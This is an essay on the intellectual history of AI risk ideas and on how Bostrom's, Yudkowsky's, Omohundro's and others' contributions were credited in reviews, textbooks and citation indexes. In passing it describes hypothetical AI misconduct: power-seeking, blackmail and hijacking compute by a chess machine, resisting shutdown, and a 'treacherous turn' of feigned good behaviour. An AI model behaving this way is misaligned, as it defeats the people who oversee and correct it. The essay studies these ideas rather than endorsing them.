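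Critics of the chapter mostly attacked its assumptions about effort and difficulty. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage 2015), a review in *Futures*, collects three of their objections. Katja Grace, who examined the book chapter by chapter on LessWrong, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve much faster. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that exponentially growing complexity might limit intelligence. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would then rise faster than any machine's effort. Hanson repeated in 2014 that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it".

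### Who had the ideas first

In an online exchange in 2022, one writer described *Superintelligence* as Yudkowsky "with the serial numbers filed off and an Oxford logo added". Another replied that this had the history backwards for at least some of the main ideas, citing a message Bostrom sent Yudkowsky on 6 December 1998. A third thought that chapter 4 took many of its terms and arguments from the 2008 debate. All three could be partly right, since the book's many ideas may have different origins.

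The 1998 message concerns what Bostrom later called the *orthogonality thesis*, that a mind could pursue almost any ultimate aim, however intelligent or unintelligent it is (p. 107). Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people enthusiastic about future technology. Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom answered that an AI could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally.

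This dated public message states the heart of the thesis two years before the institute existed. Yudkowsky held the opposite view at the time and wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible. By 2001 he had changed his mind and was writing that designers would have to make an AI friendly on purpose. The message doesn't show that Bostrom persuaded him, but it rules out the claim that Bostrom got the thesis from Yudkowsky's later writing. Both men had earlier ideas to build on. Bostrom's note mentions David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire (p. 279).

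In the same 1998 exchange, Bostrom and Yudkowsky also discussed how much haste is justified. Bostrom wrote that the 150,000 people who die each day must be weighed against everyone who might ever live, an argument he published in 2003. Yudkowsky agreed to the extent that, after billions of years of waiting, he thought the chance of success mattered more than a delay of some centuries.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things as means to those goals. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources (pp. 109–113). His main debt here is to Stephen Omohundro, whose articles of 2007 and 2008 he calls "pioneering", and he says that their underlying idea is the same as his own (p. 280). He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner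 urge, whereas most people, he notes, file tax returns without having a drive to do so.

The institute helped by hosting Omohundro at its 2007 Singularity Summit, where he gave the earlier of the two articles as a talk. Yudkowsky's line about an AI that can use your atoms for something else applies the same claim to resources, but he didn't develop it into a general list. The thesis therefore didn't originate with Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

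The origin of the *paperclip* example is harder to settle. In the book, an AI whose job is to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips or factories for them (p. 123). The notes to chapters 7 and 8 give no source for it. Bostrom was reusing an example from his own 2003 paper, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence." In March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians list about a pure intelligence devoted to manufacturing endless paperclips. The conference volume with Bostrom's paper carries only the year, so it isn't clear from these two texts who used the example first, and either man may have picked it up from the other in conversation.

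On the same pages, Bostrom tells a related story in which an AI converts the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis. He credits it to Marvin Minsky, citing Russell and Norvig's textbook (p. 282). Minsky may well have thought of it first, but Yudkowsky had told the story in *Creating Friendly AI*, and Bostrom referred readers to a draft of that document when he told his own version in 2002. He omits that reference in the 2014 note.

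The fourth idea, *hardware overhang*, comes closest to uncredited use. If computers keep getting cheaper for decades before anyone learns how to write the software for a general AI, there will already be enough hardware to run it very fast or in millions of copies, and its power will jump (p. 73). Bostrom adds the reverse case, in which the algorithms exist before the hardware to run them well. He suggests neural networks as an example, because researchers shelved them for needing too much computing power and took them up again when fast graphics chips became available (p. 274).

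Yudkowsky had discussed such stores of unused resources in the 2008 debate, where he imagined a slow AI suddenly improving after it took over poorly defended computers on the internet. In 2010 Shulman and Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg presented a paper on what happens if software arrives long after the hardware for it. Bostrom's bibliography omits the paper. Muehlhauser and Salamon called this a "computing overhang" in their 2012 chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses*. Bostrom cites the chapter only in a note about how much electricity data centres use (p. 272).

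Three of the four conditions for uncredited use clearly hold: earlier public texts existed, they made the same specific claim, and Bostrom had access to them. The fourth narrowly fails because he cites Muehlhauser and Salamon, though for something else. A reader would still assume that hardware overhang was Bostrom's idea. He had little reason to hide the source, since he credits the same people freely elsewhere. Sandberg worked at his institute and Shulman commented on the manuscript, so the idea may have become so familiar that he no longer thought of it as anyone's.

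### How reviewers assigned the credit

Ben Goertzel, who had known Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work for years, says in a long review of *Superintelligence* that there is "not really much that's new conceptually" in it (Goertzel 2015). It seemed to him that Yudkowsky had already stated every one of its "Big Ideas". He allows that Bostrom contributed many details, and compares the book with Chalmers's 2010 article, which had given careful philosophical form to arguments that others had made loosely.

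Goertzel had read Yudkowsky's messages and posts as they appeared, so his impression carries some weight, but he seldom cites a dated text that readers could check it against. He compares *Superintelligence* mainly with a 2015 collection of Yudkowsky's blog posts, which was published after Bostrom's book, although the posts themselves are older. The early text he quotes at length is "Staring into the Singularity", in which Yudkowsky looks forward to the singularity and would "like to do it sooner" than he estimates. That makes the essay a poor example of a forerunner to a book about the danger. Goertzel is also more cautious in his review's summary, where he writes that nearly all the core ideas appeared in Yudkowsky's thinking "previously or concurrently".

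Some of Goertzel's attributions are wrong. He lists six beliefs that he thinks Bostrom and Yudkowsky share. The fourth is that an AI that starts with human-friendly goals and is free to modify itself will probably end up with different ones. But both men had argued that an intelligent system will usually try to keep its goals. Yudkowsky's example was that he would refuse a pill that would make him enjoy murder. They feared that designers would get the goals wrong in the first place. Goertzel is more accurate on instrumental convergence, where he says that Bostrom's arguments are essentially Omohundro's, as Bostrom himself had said.

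His objections to the ideas are more original than his account of where they came from. He thinks little follows from the orthogonality thesis, because what is possible in principle may never happen, and people will train AIs instead of picking them at random from all possible minds. Against the claim that AIs will preserve their goals, he argues that an AI that didn't care whether its successors resembled it might win a contest with other AIs, since it could choose from a wider range of designs. This is a real difficulty for predictions about a world of many competing AIs, but a weaker objection to the case that worried Bostrom most, in which a single system gets so far ahead that it has no competitors.

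Brundage, then at Arizona State University, gave a nearly opposite account. He praised *Superintelligence* as "by far the best work on these issues to date" and complained mainly that its last chapters offered few concrete proposals. He credited Yudkowsky once, for comparing Einstein with the village idiot, the idea in chapter 4 that Bostrom attributes to him by name in the text. He presented orthogonality and instrumental convergence as Bostrom's theses and didn't connect the second with Omohundro, although he cited Omohundro's 2008 article elsewhere in the review.

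According to Brundage, earlier writing on the long-term risks of AI had mostly appeared in conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books. This list omits the institute's reports and all blog posts, and therefore most of Yudkowsky's writing. Brundage did cite Grace's post on LessWrong and Hanson's on Overcoming Bias, but he used them as replies to Bostrom and did not mention that Hanson had made the same argument against Yudkowsky in 2008.

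## 2015 to 2026: how later textbooks, surveys and histories assign credit

In 2015, Goertzel and Brundage disagreed about how much of *Superintelligence* was new. Later readers mostly learned about the subject from textbooks and surveys, which had room for only a line or two on where an idea came from. The most widely used of these is the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2020. In the third edition, Russell and Norvig had reported the dangers of advanced AI as the views of particular people, including Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro, but in the first chapter of the fourth they state the main danger as their own view.

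### Value alignment in the fourth edition

A LessWrong post reproduces the two passages that contain the argument. Russell and Norvig write that AI researchers have nearly always worked within a "standard model", in which people give a machine a complete objective and the machine pursues it. This works for chess, where the rules define winning, but it suits self-driving cars poorly, because a car whose only goal was safety would never leave the garage. They call the task of making the machine's objective agree with what people really want the *value alignment problem*. Researchers can reset a system that has the wrong objective in a laboratory but not out in the world, where a more intelligent system with the wrong objective will do more damage.

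Russell and Norvig then return to chess. They write that a machine able to reason beyond the board might blackmail its opponent or hijack extra computing power, as a logical result of having victory as its only goal. In the third edition they had presented the dangerous chess program as Omohundro's hypothesis, but they don't name him in this passage. They cite him later in the chapter, together with Yudkowsky's Oxford chapter, but only for the general concern that creating a superintelligence might be a bad idea.

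Both of the 2008 sources are therefore still cited, but only in passing. Russell and Norvig give more space to older authors. They quote Alan Turing, who said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really desire. They also mention *Superintelligence*. The term "Friendly AI", which the third edition had introduced to students, appears in neither passage.

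The fourth edition credits Yudkowsky less than the third did, but it is closer to what he thought. In the third, Russell and Norvig discussed mechanism design. They now write that if AI systems took control it would be "the result of a design failure", and that people should want machines that are "provably beneficial". Yudkowsky had taken much the same view in his chapter.

### A machine that is unsure of its goal

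Russell and Norvig's remedy is a machine that tries to do what people want but knows that it doesn't know exactly what that is. In chapter 16 they illustrate it with a robot, Robbie, who can either book an expensive hotel room for a busy woman called Harriet or ask her first. Let u be how much the booking would benefit Harriet, with a negative value if she would regret it, and let P(u) be the probability Robbie gives to each value. If he goes ahead, the expected benefit is

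EU(book) = ∫ P(u) · u du, over all values of u.

If he asks, Harriet lets him continue when u is positive and switches him off when it is negative, so all the losses become zero:

EU(ask) = ∫ P(u) · u du, over positive values of u only.

The second figure can never be lower than the first. Suppose Robbie thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40 to Harriet. Booking is worth ½ × 60 − ½ × 40 = 10 on average, and asking is worth ½ × 60 = 30. The two are equal only if Robbie is certain that Harriet won't regret the booking.

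The example assumes that Harriet judges correctly and that asking her has no downside. Russell and Norvig overstate the result in their first chapter when they write that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if" it is uncertain about the human objective. A programmer could also create that incentive by rewarding the machine for switching off.

Researchers at the institute had worked on the same problem. Burden and his colleagues summarize a 2015 workshop paper by Nate Soares and others, including Yudkowsky, about a machine with a shutdown button. According to their summary, the machine will resist shutdown if its designers make shutdown worth too little to it, and if they make it worth too much, the machine will behave so badly that people have to press the button. Making the machine exactly indifferent doesn't help either, because it will then take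 large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. Russell knew this work. He co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), the research paper that introduced the textbook's solution. "The Off-Switch Game" discusses both Omohundro and the institute's researchers, whom the textbook doesn't credit.

Part of the remedy also resembles *Creating Friendly AI*. According to Burden and his colleagues, the AI in that document has the main goal of becoming more friendly, and it uses Bayesian methods to refine its idea of friendliness from experience. But the resemblance looks like parallel discovery. There is no evidence that Russell or Norvig had read the document, and the chapter they cited does not refer to it. Russell had also proposed in 1998, three years before Yudkowsky's document, that a machine could work out people's goals by watching what they do.

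### Absorption or lost credit

Textbook authors often stop naming an idea's originators once the idea is widely known. In the *References and Further Reading* for the first chapter of another AI textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth credit the ideas they can trace to particular authors. They call most of the others "part of AI folklore" and think it would be impossible to attribute them to anyone.

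The alignment problem, as Russell and Norvig state it, fits this practice fairly well, because Wiener made the central point in 1960 and many people have restated it since. The chess machine fits less well, since it has a known author and a dated paper that was already in the bibliography, and crediting it would have taken only a few more words. Yudkowsky lost little credit for ideas that were specifically his, because neither passage uses CEV or his account of how an AI could suddenly improve, but he did lose the paragraph that had told students he had an argument.

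### Which early texts survive

Three other works are useful for comparison. The first is the philosopher Vincent Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry first published in 2020 and revised in 2026. The second is *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), a university textbook by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The third is the 2023 history by Burden and his colleagues. The table counts pre-2015 texts that the institute published or its staff wrote.

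| Work | Part counted | Number | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, 2020 | The two passages on alignment and risk | 1 | Yudkowsky's 2008 Oxford chapter |
| Burden, 2023 | Whole chapter | 2 | *Creating Friendly AI*; *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* |
| Hendrycks, 2025 | Introduction and chapters 1 to 4 | 1 | Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 chapter |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2026 | Whole bibliography | 2 | Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014); Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter on the ethics of AI (2014) |

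No text from the institute appears in more than one row, whereas all four works cite *Superintelligence* and three cite Omohundro's 2008 paper. None of the four lists by title a post from Overcoming Bias or a LessWrong post from before 2015, and none lists the reports on decision theory or *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The sample is tiny, and a specialist work on decision theory would cite different texts. But it suggests that the institute never produced a standard text that every later author felt obliged to cite, and that Bostrom's book filled that role.

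### The encyclopedia entry

In the 2020 version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Müller divided the people who took the singularity seriously into those who stress the benefits, such as Kurzweil, and those who stress the risks, such as Bostrom. He did not mention Yudkowsky in that section. In the 2026 version he names "pessimists like Bostrom or Yudkowsky" and notes that avoiding existential risk has become a common theme in the major AI companies. Yudkowsky has thus become more prominent, mainly because of a book he published with Soares in 2025, but Müller still leaves out his early documents. Müller also dropped a 2013 article in which Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis. He explains that he had to be more selective because probably more work on the ethics of AI had appeared since early 2020 than in all the years before.

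Müller cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky's 2014 chapter as one of three examples of how the "battle lines" over existential risk have hardened. The chapter is an odd choice because it is a calm introduction that also discusses biased algorithms and whether machines could have moral status, and it is much too old to show that opinions have hardened recently. He seems to have cited it because it has Yudkowsky's name on it.

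Other ideas appear under later dates or other names. Müller credits the chess machine to Omohundro's 2014 article, though Omohundro had warned of it in a conference paper six years earlier. Müller also credits the paperclip example to Bostrom's 2003 paper and the orthogonality thesis to Bostrom's 2012 article. Philosophers now argue about these ideas under the names Bostrom gave them, so a newcomer could follow their debate without learning that the institute existed. Müller and Michael Cannon, for example, have argued that the case for existential risk depends on two incompatible notions of intelligence, one that includes moral understanding and one that doesn't, while Leonard Dung has defended orthogonality.

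The entry also has a paragraph on "fanaticism", the view that a very large long-run benefit can outweigh a moderate, more certain one even if it is very unlikely. This is the problem behind Pascal's mugging. Müller cites three philosophy papers from 2022 to 2025, but neither Yudkowsky's post nor Bostrom's dialogue. The omission is reasonable, since the paragraph is short and the question is older than both works. It still shows how credit diminishes as later writers take up an idea, because Bostrom had already credited Yudkowsky only with naming the problem.

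Later works that don't cite a text sometimes also lose a useful distinction it made. Müller, citing Kurzweil, describes the singularity as a sharp break after which the development of AI is out of human control and hard to predict. Yudkowsky's 2007 page on the three singularity schools had kept such ideas separate. Müller later distinguishes Kurzweil's argument about computing power from Chalmers's argument about intelligence, but he leaves unpredictability in the definition.

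### Hendrycks's textbook

Hendrycks covers much of what the institute used to write about, including machines that pursue the wrong goal, deceive people or seek power. He cites so little of its writing partly because of his method. He thinks most people approach AI risk with "largely implicit conceptual models" and wants to replace these with explicit, time-tested ones from engineering, economics, biology and other established disciplines.

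In his discussion of power, Hendrycks supports a claim close to instrumental convergence with a much older literature about human beings and states. In his reference list, which follows the order of the text, Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter comes directly after Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) and shortly before Omohundro's 2008 paper, which is followed by several works on international relations. Scholars in that field have long argued that states seek power because they can't be sure of each other's intentions. On machines that satisfy a goal as stated but not as intended, Hendrycks cites the economist Charles Goodhart and the psychologist Donald Campbell, who wrote in the 1970s about what happens when people turn a measure into a target.

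Hendrycks may well be right that Goodhart's and Campbell's earlier work is a firmer foundation than a thought experiment about smiling faces, so this isn't lost credit in the ordinary sense. But the older disciplines have no close parallel for an AI that can redesign itself, or for one that imitates good behaviour until it is strong enough to stop. For the second case, Hendrycks uses the phrase "treacherous turn", which comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had credited Yudkowsky with a closely related point about safeguards, but only in a note, and later accounts seldom repeat credits given that way.

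Hendrycks does cite informal writing, including a blog post by the programmer Vitalik Buterin and a 2022 post on scaling laws by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist. The 2022 post appeared on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research that the LessWrong team runs.

### Burden's history

Burden and his colleagues give Yudkowsky more credit than the other three works do. They divide the history of the subject into three periods. They describe the first, up to about 2000, as mostly speculation by Turing, Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and others. In the second, Yudkowsky and Bostrom used ideas from decision theory to describe AI systems as agents that maximize expected value, and identified many possible problems on that basis. The third begins shortly after *Superintelligence*, when the success of neural networks attracted money and researchers, and experiments began.

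The chapter's section on Yudkowsky and the institute quotes the definition of CEV in full and rightly calls CEV more a design philosophy than a blueprint. Burden and his colleagues also ask how much of humanity would have to agree before the AI could act, a question that the 2004 document leaves open. They write that Yudkowsky's work marked a shift towards a "decision-theoretic, mathematical formulation". That description fits his later reports on decision theory better than the two documents they cite, which contain little mathematics.

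Burden and his colleagues say Yudkowsky founded the institute alone, but he had two co-founders. They date its name change to 2012, when it had only announced the change. They also cite "Bostrom (2018)" for a definition of instrumental convergence, but their notes list no such work.

Their omissions are more revealing than these errors. They mention the "online communities" of the period without naming Overcoming Bias or LessWrong. Their notes link to twelve Alignment Forum posts and several personal blogs, so they can't have objected to informal sources. The earliest date they give for a forum post is 2019. They use recent work wherever researchers published it, but for the years before 2015 they use books, papers and two of the institute's long documents.

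As a result, they make one of the main disputes look ten years younger than it is. They credit the basic case against sudden jumps in AI progress to Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that people usually build a slightly worse version of a technology first, especially when many of them are trying. They add that a study of past technologies by the research group AI Impacts found few sudden jumps. Christiano's argument deserves its own credit because his reasons differed from Hanson's, but Hanson had already argued against a sudden jump in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky.

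The institute's critics lose credit in the same way. Burden and his colleagues report an objection by the researcher Ben Garfinkel to the claim that most ways of designing an AI would make it seek power. Garfinkel pointed out that most ways of arranging open and closed windows on an airplane leave at least one open, but engineers don't pick an arrangement at random. Goertzel had made a similar objection in his 2015 review, but the chapter doesn't mention him.

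Burden and his colleagues conclude that the case for existential risk never depended on a sudden jump, since gradual progress could also end badly, and that the other disputed premises of the early arguments remain plausible but unproven. They regard questioning earlier thinking as progress. That judgement also helps to explain why the early writing has few citations, because researchers seldom go back to the first statement of an argument that others have since revised.

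### Critics of the informal literature

Some scholars think the way the field publishes affects how much outsiders should trust it. In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions as connected activities of a single community. They argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that people need to understand this culture to evaluate the community's claims.

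They were writing about a much larger and richer field than the institute's early circle, but the point applies to both. When the same people write the posts, comment on them and later turn them into papers, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. That overlap does not make any particular argument wrong, and outsiders such as Campbell-Moore could check a precise argument for themselves.

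Informal publishing also exposed the institute to complaints that it could have answered. In 2020 Müller wrote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that nobody had investigated the assumptions behind superintelligence in detail, and that neither Kurzweil nor Bostrom discussed intelligence at any length in their books. Müller doesn't discuss Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power or *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* in that section, though he might have found them inadequate.

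People who wanted to cite this literature sometimes had to ask where to find it. In the forum thread *The ethics of AI for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, readers suggested sources for a planned reference entry. One pointed to Muehlhauser's articles on the history of thinking about AI risk since 1863 and mentioned a paper of their own. Another, who worked on AI ethics at an organization, asked for important papers that a quick literature search might miss.

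### What a citation count misses

The four works also show why citation counts are a poor guide to the institute's influence. Indexing software matches citations by name, title, year and place of publication, and these authors give different versions of each when they cite the institute's writing.

The 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry misspells Yudkowsky's name as "Yudkovski" in both citations of works he co-wrote, though the 2020 version spelled it correctly. An index that relied on authors' names could miss both works.

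References also differ on where a work was published. Müller lists Bostrom's 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI in a conference volume, while Burden and his colleagues list it in a journal, the *Review of Contemporary Philosophy*. Software may count these as two papers and divide the citations between them. The institute's change of name causes a similar problem. Burden and his colleagues name the Singularity Institute as the publisher of the CEV document but give a web address that belongs to its successor. Older references give an address on the institute's former website, so readers who follow them may not reach the text, and software may count the old and new references as different documents.

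A citation can also omit an author's name by giving only a co-author's or an editor's. The reference to Soares's paper on the shutdown button includes Yudkowsky only under "et al." Müller cites *Singularity Hypotheses* as a whole, under its editors' names, so the institute's chapters in it get no citations of their own, whereas Hendrycks cites Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter separately. Chalmers's footnotes to *Creating Friendly AI* are an earlier example of such an omission.

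A citation index will find nearly every citation of *Superintelligence*, because a book from Oxford University Press has one title, one publisher and a stable record. Web documents and blog posts lose the most citations, especially when authors cite a later chapter instead. Citation counts therefore tend to shift credit from Yudkowsky to Bostrom, and from the early 2000s to the years after 2008.

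Other errors overstate Yudkowsky's reception outside the institute. Muehlhauser compiled a bibliography of AI risk for the institute in 2012. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy published a survey of proposed responses to the risk in the journal *Physica Scripta* in 2014, after an earlier version had appeared as an institute report. Both are good guides to what people close to the institute considered worth reading. But Muehlhauser was its director and Sotala had worked with it, so their references to Yudkowsky are weak evidence of his reception elsewhere. An index would still count the survey's references as ordinary academic citations.

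Systematic reviews can have the opposite bias by design. In "AI Safety for Everyone" (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research and found a great deal of practical work on problems such as robustness and interpretability. That restriction makes sense for their question, which was what AI safety researchers study, but not for tracing the institute's influence, because it would exclude nearly everything the institute published before 2012.

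A citation count also gives a passing mention the same weight as a discussion of the work. Russell and Norvig cited Yudkowsky's Oxford chapter in both editions, and an index counts the two citations equally, although the second gives only his name and a year.
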